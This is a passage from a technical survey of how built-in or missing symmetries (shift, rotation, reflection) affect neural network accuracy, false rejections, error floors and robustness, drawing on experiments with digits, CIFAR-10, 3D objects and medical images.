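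Zhang trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with and without shifted copies of the images. Without shifted copies, a fairly strong blur raised accuracy on unshifted test images from 91.6% to 93.2%. With them, the blur changed accuracy only from 93.4% to 93.1%, but still raised consistency from 96.6% to 98.4%. Built-in invariance therefore improved accuracy when the training data didn't include shifted images, and made little difference to accuracy when it did.

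*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, 2026) presents a method that centres each feature map on its largest value before shrinking it, which makes the output exactly invariant to cyclic shifts. On CIFAR-10 the method raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 91.96% to 95.54%, a far larger gain than any on ImageNet, but exact invariance explains little of it. Blurring alone reached 94.28% accuracy, with 98.1% consistency. Combining polyphase sampling with a blur brought consistency to 100% and accuracy to 94.48%, only 0.2 points higher. The new method added another point at the same 100% consistency, so something other than shift invariance must account for that point. A further comparison, labelled only "DA" and probably standing for data augmentation, reached 94.22% without any of these repairs.

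## How can a missing symmetry make a network reject valid inputs?

A network that lacks one of the data's symmetries can learn to recognise an object in some poses and fail on the same object in others. To say exactly what goes wrong, take a single class. An input is valid if it belongs to the class, and the network accepts an input if it assigns it to the class. The network can err in two ways:

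$$P(\text{error}) = P(\text{valid but rejected}) + P(\text{invalid but accepted}).$$

The first term is the rate of *false rejection* and the second is the rate of *false acceptance*. A missing symmetry mainly raises false rejection, because the class contains whole orbits and the network has learned only parts of them. A wrong symmetry can raise either, because it makes the network give valid and invalid inputs the same answer. If the network must always choose one of several classes, each mistake is a false rejection for the correct class and a false acceptance for the chosen one, as when it labels a cat "dog".

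In this example, each image is a ring of eight pixels. The valid images have two neighbouring bright pixels, and the pair can start at any of the eight positions. The eight invalid images have one dark pixel between the two bright ones. The training data contain the valid pattern at four positions, and the test uses all sixteen images equally often.

| Learner | Valid images rejected | Invalid images accepted | Error |
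|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only the stored images | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 25% |
| Accepts any shift of a stored image | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0% |
| Accepts everything | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 50% |

The shift-invariant learner in the second row would have needed only one example. The third learner also rejects no valid inputs, so a low false rejection rate means little without the false acceptance rate.

### A digit with one pose missing

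Real networks fall between the first two rows, since they accept many inputs that were not in their training data. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) tested whether a network trained on most classes in every pose will recognise another class in a pose missing from that class's training examples. They compare this to a child who turns toys over in every direction but sees heavy furniture from only a few sides.

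Perin and Deny made eight copies of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, at rotations 45 degrees apart. They then chose one digit, such as 5, and removed all its upright images from the training data, while the other nine digits kept all eight poses. A random tenth of the remaining images served as an ordinary test set, and the upright 5s formed a second one. They trained a multilayer perceptron (a stack of dense layers), a small convolutional network with dense final layers, and a small vision transformer, and repeated the experiment with each of the ten digits as the incomplete class.

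All three networks did about as well on the ordinary test set as on the training data, but much worse on the missing pose. The networks normally trained for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, and going beyond 1,000 epochs did not help. This makes it unlikely that the problem would be solved by *grokking*, the sudden generalisation that some networks show on arithmetic tasks long after they have fitted their training data. Adding more angles did help, and with enough of them the networks classified the missing pose correctly.

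The digits 6 and 9 are a poor test of this. An upside-down 9 looks much like an upright 6, so when upright 6s are missing from the training data, that shape appears there only with the label "9". Rejecting an upright 6 is then consistent with the training data. The same problem arises when upright 9s are missing, but it doesn't affect the other eight digits.

Perin and Deny point out that the missing pose lies outside the training distribution. An upright 5 could not have appeared in training, so the failure isn't test error in the usual sense. The networks generalised well by the usual measure, although none had rotation symmetry built in. The experiment therefore shows that a network can lack a symmetry of the data and still have low test error, at least when the training data cover nearly every pose.

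### What a very wide network does

Perin and Deny explain the failure using a mathematical simplification, the limit of infinitely wide layers. The *width* of a layer is its number of units, or of feature maps in a convolutional layer. As the width grows, with the starting weights scaled down to match, each inner weight needs to change less for the network to fit the data, and the output depends almost linearly on these small changes. Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that in the infinite-width limit, training by gradient descent on squared error gives the same predictions as a much older method, *kernel regression*.

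A *kernel* $k(x,x')$ is a measure of how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x),$$

where the $x_i$ are the training inputs and the numbers $\alpha_i$ make $f$ fit the training labels. A new input thus gets its answer from the labels of the training inputs it resembles. In the wide limit, the architecture fixes the kernel before training, and training never changes it.

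Now take one image from each of two classes, with all $N$ rotations of each. One class has the label $+1$ and the other $-1$. Arrange the $2N$ images around a ring so that the labels alternate, and remove one image with the label $+1$ from the training data. If the similarity of two images depends only on how far apart they are on the ring, the table of all similarities, $K$, is a circulant matrix, like the matrix of a convolution. Its eigenvectors are waves around the ring. Each wave has an eigenvalue $\lambda$, and the larger the eigenvalue, the more readily kernel regression fits labels that follow that wave. Perin and Deny derive the error on the missing image:

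$$\varepsilon = \frac{\lambda_N^{-1}}{\langle \lambda^{-1} \rangle}.$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda_N$ belongs to the highest-frequency wave, which changes sign at every step, as the labels do. The denominator is the average of $1/\lambda$ over all the waves. The prediction is $1-\varepsilon$, so the model still classifies the missing image correctly whenever $\varepsilon$ is less than 1.

The derivation is short. Kernel regression fills in the missing label with the value that makes the cost $y^{\mathsf T}K^{-1}y$ of the full list of labels $y$ as small as possible. This cost charges $1/\lambda$ for each unit of a wave's energy. Suppose that the filled-in label falls short of $+1$ by $\varepsilon$. Then $y$ is the list of true labels, which is purely the fastest wave, minus a spike of height $\varepsilon$ at the missing image. A spike contains every wave in equal measure, so the cost is

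$$\frac{2N}{\lambda_N} - \frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda_N} + \varepsilon^2 \langle\lambda^{-1}\rangle,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives the formula.

The smallest example has two images per class. Each image has similarity 1 to itself, $s$ to the other image of its class, and $d$ to each image of the opposite class. The similarity matrix has eigenvalues $1+s+2d$, $1-s$ (twice) and, for the fastest wave, $1+s-2d$.

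| Situation | $s$ | $d$ | Fastest wave's eigenvalue | Error $\varepsilon$ | Prediction (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes close together | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.51 | −1.51 |
| Classes further apart | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Orbit also denser | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Kernel invariant | 1 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the missing image resembles the wrong class more than its own, and the network rejects it. Separating the classes raises $\lambda_N$, which shrinks the numerator. Packing an orbit more densely makes its members more alike, which pushes some of the other eigenvalues towards zero and increases the denominator. In the last row, the kernel treats both images of a class as identical, so $1-s$ is zero, its inverse is infinite, and the error vanishes.

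For the perceptron, these two influences roughly follow pixel-by-pixel distances between images. The first follows the distance between the average images of the two orbits. The second follows the inverse of an orbit's radius, which is the distance from any of its members to their average. A perfectly round "o" has a radius of zero because rotation doesn't change it. Rotation moves most digits a long way in pixel space, and Perin and Deny remark that an upside-down 4 may be closer to a 6 than to an upright 4. The other class's complete orbit doesn't help, because it enters the calculation only as a set of nearby points with the opposite label, not as evidence that rotation leaves labels unchanged.

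The theory fits real digits only approximately. Two digits' orbits don't alternate evenly around a ring, so Perin and Deny averaged the similarity matrix along its diagonals to make it circulant, a step they admit has no justification in advance. The formula still tracked the exact kernel error across many pairs of digits, and it agreed qualitatively with the results of a perceptron of ordinary width and training. They then tested ten classes with thirteen original images each. Predicted accuracy on the missing pose rose gradually as they added angles, and so did a trained perceptron's accuracy, with no sudden jump to suggest that the perceptron had learned the symmetry.

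### Convolutional networks on shifts and rotations

A convolutional network has a different kernel because it compares images through small neighbourhoods. Perin and Deny worked out what happens with a dense output layer and with global average pooling, on digits with a missing shift and digits with a missing rotation.

| Output | Missing shift | Missing rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | No guarantee; poor results | No guarantee; success depends on the digits, as with the perceptron |
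| Global average pooling | Guaranteed; zero error | No guarantee, yet very low error |

The dense output layer does not use the equivariance of the layers below it, as in the AlexNet and VGG16 networks that Biscione and Bowers tested. With pooling, all shifted copies of a digit have the same kernel value, as in the last row of the small example, and the error was zero to machine precision.

The pooled network's low error on rotations is hard to explain with the theory. Nothing in the network's design makes it invariant to rotation, and the formula matched its errors less closely than it matched the other networks' errors. Perin and Deny have no full explanation, but they speculate that the pooled network finds local structure that all the rotated copies share. This is plausible because rotating an image both moves and turns each small patch. Pooling compensates for the move, so only the turn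 remains, and a short piece of pen stroke still looks like one after a 45-degree turn.

A further test by Perin and Deny fits this account. When they used filters four pixels wide and moved them in steps of four, so that the windows no longer overlapped, the pooled network misclassified some pairs of digits. At this stride, pooling can no longer remove the shift completely.

If this is right, built-in shift symmetry also makes a network less likely to reject valid inputs under a transformation that isn't a shift. That complicates the popular explanation of why convolutional networks generalise, because a network can benefit from a symmetry that doesn't match the transformation being tested.

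### Can a network learn the symmetry after all?

Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that their designers did not build in. This is too strong for networks in general, because the proof assumes a fixed kernel, whereas networks of ordinary width change their features during training. Perin and Deny say they can't rule out that such networks could learn the symmetry.

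There is already some evidence that a network can carry tolerance to shifts from old classes to new ones. After training on photographs, Biscione and Bowers's VGG16 recognised most letters in places where it had never seen them. Perin and Deny looked for this kind of transfer and didn't find it. But VGG16 had an advantage because its convolutional layers were already close to equivariant, so only the dense layers had to learn to ignore position.

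*Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin, 2026) gives a cleaner case, without convolution. The learner fits a kernel to the data, measures which input directions most affect the fitted function, gives those directions more weight in the kernel, and repeats. The task was arithmetic modulo a prime number, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 61. The sum stays the same if the two numbers are swapped, or if one goes up by 1 and the other down by 1. After training on a random half of the 3,721 possible pairs, the learner got every remaining pair right, and its adjusted kernel encoded these symmetries.

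When Tomàs and colleagues trained a learner with an adaptable kernel on every pair in an addition table except the 61 doubles, such as 7 + 7, it got none of the doubles right. That training set was symmetric because it contained each pair in both orders. Deleting a single random pair broke the symmetry and raised accuracy on the held-out pairs to 98% with one type of kernel. A second type reached 91% after 200 deletions. Deleting pairs together with their mirror images did not improve accuracy. So such a learner can discover a symmetry from incomplete data, but which examples are missing can matter more than how many. The experiment used addition rather than images, so we can't infer from it how often image classifiers do this.

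### When gaps in orbits raise ordinary test error

In the ring of eight pixels, the effect of a missing symmetry on ordinary test error depends on where the valid pattern can occur. If it only ever occurs at the four positions seen in training, the learner that stores images has no test error, and it will reject valid inputs only if the pattern later starts to appear at other positions. But if all eight positions are equally likely and the training sample happened to contain only four of them, the same learner, with the same stored images, rejects half of the valid inputs in an ordinary test.

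Such gaps are common in small samples. If each of $n$ training examples appears at a random position out of eight, any given position is missing with probability $(7/8)^n$. The learner that stores images therefore rejects, on average, 59% of valid test inputs after 4 examples, 34% after 8, 12% after 16 and 1.4% after 32. A shift-invariant learner rejects none after the first example. The missing symmetry raises the sample complexity, but its effect shrinks as the training examples cover more of the positions.

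The gaps are much harder to fill when the data has several symmetries. If the pattern can also take eight orientations, there are 64 combinations, and after 32 examples the same learner still rejects 60% of valid inputs. Perin and Deny suggest that this growth in combinations may partly explain why image networks need such large training sets and why they fail on rare combinations, such as an object that is both rotated and unusually large or small.

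These percentages overstate the harm to real networks, which do more than store images. A gap in the training data does harm only if it is wide by the network's measure of similarity. A network can easily recognise a digit halfway between two familiar angles five degrees apart, but it may fail if those angles are 90 degrees apart. This fits Zhang's finding that blurring improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 only when the training data lacked shifted copies of the images.

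### Detectors that flag familiar objects

An *out-of-distribution detector* scores each input and rejects it as foreign if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. For example, it is meant to stop a dog-breed classifier from assigning a breed to a photograph of a lorry. Rejecting a dog merely because the photograph looks unusual is a false rejection.

Early research mostly overlooked this error. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced tests in which a detector must accept images of known classes whose appearance has changed, and still flag images of new classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a later set of benchmarks, gives the example of a blurry image of a dog, which still shows a dog. When *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested detectors on corrupted photographs of known classes, every detector reacted to the corruption.

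Whether rejecting the blurry dog is a fault depends on the detector's purpose. If the classifier would have mistaken the dog for a cat, flagging the image prevents an error, and *ImageNet-OOD* describes a scoring method that doesn't penalise detectors for this. The evidence is also only loosely related to symmetry, because these benchmarks use corruptions and changes of style. Many of these, unlike rotations, destroy information and so can't belong to a symmetry group.

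### Objects in unusual poses

Unlike turning a photograph, turning a real object in space reveals some surfaces and hides others. Rearranging the pixels of one view therefore can't produce the next, so a designer can't build in this symmetry the way Cohen and Welling built in quarter turns of the image.

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on 147 computer-rendered images of 51 objects, upright and rotated. Each image had two possible names to choose from, so guessing would score 50%. Five large image classifiers, including both convolutional networks and transformers, averaged 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on rotated ones. People with unlimited time scored 98.0% on upright objects and 98.9% on rotated ones. When people saw each image for only 40 milliseconds, their score on rotated objects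 fell to 69.8%, close to the networks' 67.1%.

Ollikka and colleagues chose nearly half of the rotated images because another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified them, which somewhat biased the test against the networks. On the rotated images that EfficientNet classified correctly, the five classifiers averaged 80%, still well below human accuracy.

In 2024, people did better than most models on the rotated objects, but scores varied widely among vision-language models, which take in both images and text. Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8%, GPT-4o 84.8% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7%, which is almost the human score.

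In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of images and asked whether rotating the first image could produce the second. Half of the pairs were true matches. The table gives the two kinds of error, accepting a false match and rejecting a true one, for two of the models.

| Images | GPT-5.2: true pairs rejected | GPT-5.2: false pairs accepted | Gemini 2.5 Pro: true pairs rejected | Gemini 2.5 Pro: false pairs accepted |
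|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1.0% | 0.0% | 14.7% | 0.0% |
| Sketches of objects | 15.2% | 0.3% | 26.8% | 0.2% |
| Handwritten characters, 50 scripts | 29.8% | 19.1% | 44.9% | 1.3% |
| Printed English letters | 46.6% | 4.9% | 21.4% | 0.0% |

Most of the errors are false rejections. The models do best on photographs, where they can name the object in both images and compare the names, and worse where they must rely almost entirely on shape. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, answered "no" to every pair of handwritten English letters. Its overall accuracy was exactly 50%, which hides the fact that it rejected every matching pair.

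Some of these rejections may be due to the question asked rather than the models' vision. Qiu and colleagues found that models were more accurate when asked whether two images showed the same object than when asked whether one was a rotated version of the other. A model may therefore recognise the object in both images and still answer wrongly about the rotation.

Recognising an object in any pose requires only invariance, but estimating how far it has turned requires features that keep track of its pose, as equivariant features do. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), twelve vision-language models averaged 87.8% accuracy at telling whether an object had turned, but failed systematically at estimating the angle. Newer models are improving quickly on related tasks. *MultiView-Bench* (2026) requires a model to combine several views of a scene, and on its three-dimensional task with three degrees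 of freedom, accuracy rose from 6% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.8.

Data augmentation is harder for rotations in depth than for shifts or flat rotations, because a computer can't produce the back of a chair from a photograph of its front. Abbas and Deny (2022) argued in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* that one would have to collect huge numbers of images of objects in odd poses, which they considered impractical at the scale of modern training sets.

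Training on several views of the same scene seems to avoid this problem. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) compared people with VGGT, a model trained this way, at finding the one object that didn't match the others when the viewpoint changed. VGGT reached a normalised accuracy of 83.0% and people 78.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. DINOv2, which learned from single images and supplies VGGT's first stage of processing, reached 28.5%.

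## What does a symmetry that the data lacks cost?

A network that lacks one of the data's symmetries can make up for it with more training examples, but more examples cannot correct for a built-in symmetry that the data lacks. If a network's design forces it to give an image and its upside-down copy the same label, it will confuse 6 with 9 however many digits it trains on. One can often calculate how much error this causes before training the network.

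### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

A symmetry that the data lacks doesn't always do this kind of damage, because some transformations produce inputs that never occur. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes three cases. Let $f(x)$ be the correct answer for an input $x$, and $p(x)$ the probability of $x$. Take an input $x$ that occurs and a transformation $g$ from the network's group.

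| Equivariance of the network at $x$ under $g$ | Does $gx$ occur? | Is $f(gx) = g\,f(x)$? | Example: a half turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | yes | 0 stays a 0 |
| Incorrect | yes | no | 6 becomes a 9 |
| Extrinsic | no | the data give no answer | 4 becomes a shape that is no digit |

A single network can have all three at once, as this one does on digits. The distinction may explain why quarter turns and reflections did no harm in Cohen and Welling's CIFAR-10 network. Mirrored cars might well appear in the dataset, so the reflections are correct. The turns are mostly extrinsic, and no label conflicts with them.

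### The error floor

The error rate of an invariant classifier $h$ is the total probability of the inputs it labels wrongly, and one can add this up orbit by orbit. Whatever label $y$ the classifier chooses for an orbit $O$, it errs on every input in $O$ whose correct label isn't $y$. Its best choice is the *majority label*, the one with the most probability behind it. Hence

$$\text{err}(h) \;\ge\; \sum_{O}\; \min_{y} \sum_{x \in O,\; f(x) \neq y} p(x).$$

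For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums.

Wang and colleagues work through a case with four inputs and a network invariant to one transformation, which swaps them in pairs. The network must therefore give both inputs in a pair the same label. The inputs in one pair have probabilities 0.3 and 0.4 and opposite labels, while those in the other pair share a label. On the first pair, the network errs with probability 0.3 if it uses the likelier input's label and 0.4 otherwise. It can label the second pair correctly, so its error is at least 0.3. A flexible enough invariant network can achieve this minimum, which means that with unlimited data the symmetry adds 0.3 to the error.

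The same reasoning applies to the ordinary convolutional network. Suppose it must classify whether a dot lies in the left or right half of a ring of pixels. All the positions form one orbit under shifts, and half of them have each label, so a network that is exactly invariant to shifts can do no better than chance. Networks used in practice can do better because zero padding breaks the exact invariance.

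When the answer is a number, an invariant model must output one number $c$ for the whole orbit. The value of $c$ that minimises the expected squared error is the mean of the correct answers over the orbit, and what remains is their variance:

$$\text{err}(h) \;\ge\; \sum_{O} p(O)\, \operatorname{Var}_{O}[f],$$

with each input weighted by its probability. If the two conflicting inputs above had the correct answers 0 and 1, the best output would be $0.4/0.7 \approx 0.57$, and the pair would add about 0.17 to the error.

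Equivariant models have a similar error floor. If the transformations rotate or reflect the output, the floor is calculated by undoing the transformation on each correct answer and then taking the variance. Suppose the correct answer is always an arrow of length 1 pointing up, whichever way the input faces. Undoing the rotation for each of the four quarter-turn positions gives arrows in four directions, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The best equivariant model outputs an arrow of length zero and is always wrong, whereas an invariant model could be perfect. Wang and colleagues tested both floors by training networks on 100 randomly generated functions for each. The errors exceeded the floors by only 0.2% and 0.1% on average.

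The formulas are hard to use in practice because they depend on $p$ and $f$, which are rarely known. Wang and colleagues call this the main limitation of their theory.

### Sixes and nines

Wang and colleagues trained two five-layer networks of similar size on 5,000 images of printed digits. One was an ordinary convolutional network, and the other was invariant to quarter turns and flips. A half turn swaps 6 and 9, so the invariant network should get only half of these two digits right. Since the ten digits were equally common, this would limit its accuracy to 90%. They repeated the experiment with handwritten digits.

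| Accuracy (%) | Overall | 6 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed, ordinary network | 96.62 | 94.93 | 96.13 | 97.06 | 93.65 |
| Printed, invariant network | 92.50 | 63.08 | 76.17 | 96.94 | 95.88 |
| Printed, predicted ceiling | 90 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Handwritten, ordinary network | 98.21 | 97.99 | 96.81 | 98.62 | 96.98 |
| Handwritten, invariant network | 96.15 | 93.71 | 95.34 | 91.84 | 97.73 |

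The loss on printed digits falls almost entirely on 6 and 9, as predicted. On 8, which looks the same after a half turn, the invariant network did slightly better than the ordinary one.

But the network also scored 92.5%, above its calculated ceiling of 90%. This would be impossible if an upside-down 9 were exactly a 6, as the calculation assumes. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two shapes differ slightly in some fonts. In those fonts, an upside-down 9 never occurs as a 6, so the equivariance is extrinsic and the network can learn the small difference in shape.

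The error floor counts only exact matches, and hardly any two photographs are exact rotated copies of each other, so the floor is close to zero for natural images. In practice, the drop in accuracy depends on how hard it is for the network to separate near matches, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Handwritten 6s and 9s differ from each other more than printed ones do, and the invariant network lost much less accuracy on them. Its largest loss was on 2, because a handwritten 2 flipped top to bottom looks like a 5. It also lost accuracy on 4 and 7, which can look alike after a quarter turn and a flip.

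### When the transformed inputs never occur

Extrinsic equivariance does not raise the error floor, so whether it helps or harms has to be determined by experiment. It has helped in some experiments and harmed in others.

Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) found in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* that building in a symmetry the data lacks can help. They gave networks two images of three coloured ducks, with every duck turned by the same multiple of 45 degrees in the second image, and trained them to predict the angle. Rotating both images together doesn't change the answer, so invariance to such rotations is correct when the camera is directly overhead. When the camera is at a slant, turning the ducks is not the same as rotating the image, so rotated images never occur in the data and the invariance is extrinsic. The invariant network still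 did better than an ordinary convolutional network of similar size, especially with little training data. Training the ordinary network on rotated copies of the images helped nearly as much.

A variant of the same task made the symmetry incorrect by changing the sign of the correct answer whenever the yellow duck stood to the left of the orange one, so that a clockwise turn counted as anticlockwise. Turning the scene can swap the ducks' left-right order, which an invariant network can't detect. The sign change doesn't affect two of the eight possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. On the other six, the network can be right only half the time, so its maximum accuracy is $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 62.5\%$. The trained network's accuracy matched that figure, and the ordinary network's exceeded it.

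The 2023 paper describes a robot task in which extrinsic equivariance does harm. A simulated arm had to push a cube to one side of its workspace and a triangle to the other. The control network was equivariant to left-right mirroring, so it could not distinguish the two sides by position. Wang and colleagues coloured the sides in different shades of grey, taken from ten bands that alternated between left and right, so that the mirror image of a scene could never occur. The mirror-equivariant network succeeded in 71.5% of trials and an ordinary convolutional one in 99.5%. The equivariant network had to learn which bands belonged to which side, while the ordinary network could use position.

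In a smaller example, the points $(0,0,1)$ and $(1,1,1)$ belong to one class and $(0,1,-1)$ and $(1,0,-1)$ to another. A linear classifier can separate them by the sign of the third coordinate. If it must be invariant to flipping that sign, even though none of the flipped points occurs in the data, it can use only the first two coordinates. Opposite corners of a square then share a class, so no straight line separates the classes and the classifier gets at most three of the four points right. A more flexible model with the same invariance could still separate them, but it would have to learn a nonlinear boundary, which is harder.

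So extrinsic equivariance harms a network when it removes the easiest clue to the answer. In the duck task, the orientation of the whole picture was not such a clue. Wang and colleagues do not give a general theory of when to expect extrinsic equivariance to help or harm.

### Excessive invariance

Networks can also learn too much invariance in training, even if nobody built it in. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, looked for changes to an image that alter its correct class but leave the network's output the same. An ordinary classifier discards information from layer to layer, so they couldn't run one backwards to find such changes and built a reversible one instead. Its last layer holds as many numbers as the image. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these are the class scores, and the rest don't affect the classification.

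They then took the scores from one photograph and the ignored numbers from another, and ran the network in reverse. The resulting images looked like the second photograph but had exactly the first one's scores for all 1,000 classes. The network's error on ordinary test photographs was 29.5%, close to the standard VGG-19's 28.7%. ResNet-152 isn't reversible, but gradient descent found similar images for it, with scores that matched only approximately.

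Any classifier that turns some 150,000 pixel values into 1,000 scores must give many images the same output, but surprisingly many of the images that match a given one plainly show something else. Ordinary tests don't include such composites, so a network can be excessively invariant and still have low test error. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of this invariance to the usual training objective, *cross-entropy*, which rewards a network for giving the correct label a high probability. Once a few features suffice for that, the objective doesn't favour using the others.

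Attempts to make networks more robust can make this worse. An *adversarial example* is usually an input with a tiny change that people ignore but that flips the network's answer. The standard defence trains the network to keep its answer constant under all changes up to a certain size. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out that if changes of that size can turn a 3 into a 5, the defended network must get the 5 wrong.

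Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on a model that, for 87% of handwritten test digits, was guaranteed to give the test set's label as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered 100 digits within that limit, trying to make people read them as different digits. A program succeeded with 37% of the images, and changes made by hand succeeded with 88%. The model agreed with human readers on 60% of the program's images and 12% of the handmade ones. These figures are close to the shares of images that people still read as the original digit, as the guarantee implies, because the model kept the original label even when it had become wrong. Across the models they tested, those more robust to small changes tended to disagree with people more often on such images.

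One could avoid the dilemma with a measure of distance under which images of the same class are always closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as the classification task itself, because one could then label any new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. Specifying exactly which changes a network should ignore is therefore as hard as classifying the images. Tramèr and colleagues ran their experiments only on handwritten digits, because no one could then train strongly robust models on harder images.

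*Stretching Beyond the Obvious (2025)* extends the finding to networks trained on richer images. It introduces a search for images that change a network's internal features as much as possible while keeping a chosen unit's response the same. People and other networks were much worse at recognising the images when the search changed features in the deep layers of an adversarially trained network. The trend was the opposite for ordinary networks. Adversarial training brings networks closer to human perception at the level of pixels, but evidently not in the invariances of their deeper layers.

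### Approximate symmetry and the best amount of it

Much real data falls between having a symmetry and lacking it. A 6 is still a 6 after a rotation of 20 degrees, but not after one of 180 degrees. *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (Petrache and Trivedi, 2023) describes such cases with two numbers, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and the fraction $\lambda$ of the group's transformations that change a model's loss by at most $\varepsilon$ on every example. If $\lambda = 1$ and $\varepsilon$ is small but positive, the symmetry is *approximate*, meaning that every transformation nearly preserves the loss. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the symmetry is *partial*, as with the rotated 6.

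They then bound the sum of two errors. One is the gap between a model's performance on its $n$ training examples and on new data. The other is the error that remains even for the best model of the permitted kind. Apart from constant factors and a term that doesn't depend on the symmetry, the bound for a finite group and a large enough sample is

$$2\varepsilon \;+\; \big(C\lambda^{1/d} - \varepsilon\big)_+^2 \;+\; \frac{C_1}{\sqrt{n\lambda}}.$$

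$d$ is the dimension of the group, $C$ grows with how fast the correct answer can change, and the subscript plus means that negative values count as zero. Imposing more symmetry raises $\lambda$. This shrinks the last term, as extra training examples would, but raises the middle term, because the model has less freedom to fit the truth. When $\varepsilon = 0$, exactly one value of $\lambda$ is best.

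For $d = 1$, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\lambda^* = \left(\frac{C_1}{4C^2\sqrt{n}}\right)^{2/5}.$$

With $C = C_1 = 0.04$, the constants Petrache and Trivedi use for illustration, the best fraction falls from about 0.33 for 10,000 examples to about 0.13 for a million, so it is better to impose less symmetry when there is more data.

The theorem supports a weaker conclusion than the one Petrache and Trivedi draw from it, which is that the best model is one whose symmetry matches the data's. The formula is an upper limit on the error, and the value of $\lambda$ that minimises the limit need not minimise the error itself. $C$ also doesn't fall to zero when the data are perfectly symmetric, so the formula penalises symmetry even where it does no harm. An intermediate result in the same paper avoids this problem because it compares the correct answers across each orbit and gives zero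 when they agree. The trade-off is real, but a designer can't use the theorem to choose how much symmetry to build in, and Petrache and Trivedi say that sharper values would need bounds for specific tasks.

### Softening the constraint

A designer who doesn't know the right amount can let training find it. Berndt and Stühmer (2026), in *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-Based Regularisation*, start from an unconstrained layer with weight matrix $W$ and split it into two parts. The equivariant part $P(W)$ is the average, over the whole group, of what one gets by transforming the input, applying $W$, and undoing the transformation on the output. For shifts on a ring, this replaces each wrapped diagonal of the matrix by its mean, which makes the matrix circulant and so turns the layer into a convolution. With two pixels, for example,

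$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Training then minimises

$$\text{task loss} + a\,\|P(W)\|^2 + b\,\|W - P(W)\|^2,$$

where the double bars stand for the size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the example the squared sizes are 8.5 and 2.5, which add up to the 11 of the original matrix. If $a = b$, the penalty is therefore ordinary weight decay, a common way to keep weights small, and favours no symmetry. Raising $b$ makes every departure from equivariance more expensive, and a very large $b$ amounts to the strict constraint. In between, the layer can depart from the symmetry where the data reward it enough.

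Berndt and Stühmer tested this on three sets of three-dimensional medical images, with rotation as the symmetry.

| Accuracy | Organs | Synapses | Nodules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.920 | 0.716 | 0.873 |
| Strictly rotation-equivariant | 0.607 | 0.738 | 0.873 |
| Softened constraint | 0.933 | 0.774 | 0.862 |

The strict network performed very poorly on organs, where the classes include left and right kidneys and left and right femurs. It tended to confuse left with right, and the softened network did so much less. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the strict network had 0.1 million weights, against 2 million for the softened one and 18.1 million for the ordinary one. But equally strict networks matched or beat the ordinary one on the other two tasks, synapses and nodules, so small size alone is unlikely to explain the poor result on organs. The best setting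 of $b$ was low for organs and higher for the other two tasks. Softening did not improve results on nodules.

Choosing $b$ for each task takes repeated training runs. In *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation*, Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues (2026) let each layer learn how far to depart from strict symmetry, with a proven limit that shrinks to zero as the layer's data become symmetric. They tested this by classifying 3D shapes, such as furniture, given as clouds of 300 points. When all the shapes stood in a standard pose, a strictly rotation-invariant network scored 68% and the softened one 90%, because the pose helps identify the object.

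When every shape had a random orientation, the symmetry was correct, and the strict network again scored 68%. The network with extra freedom lost that freedom during training, as the theory predicts, and became fully equivariant, yet it scored 80%. Mismatch can't explain the twelve-point gap, because both finished networks had the same symmetry. Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues attribute such gains to easier training, because a strict constraint can block gradient descent's path to a good solution. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation (2026)* also reports that models with a constraint relaxed during training and restored afterwards match or beat strict ones. Some of the harm that researchers attribute to a wrong symmetry may therefore come from the difficulty of training under any strict constraint.

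## How much does a correct symmetry reduce test error?

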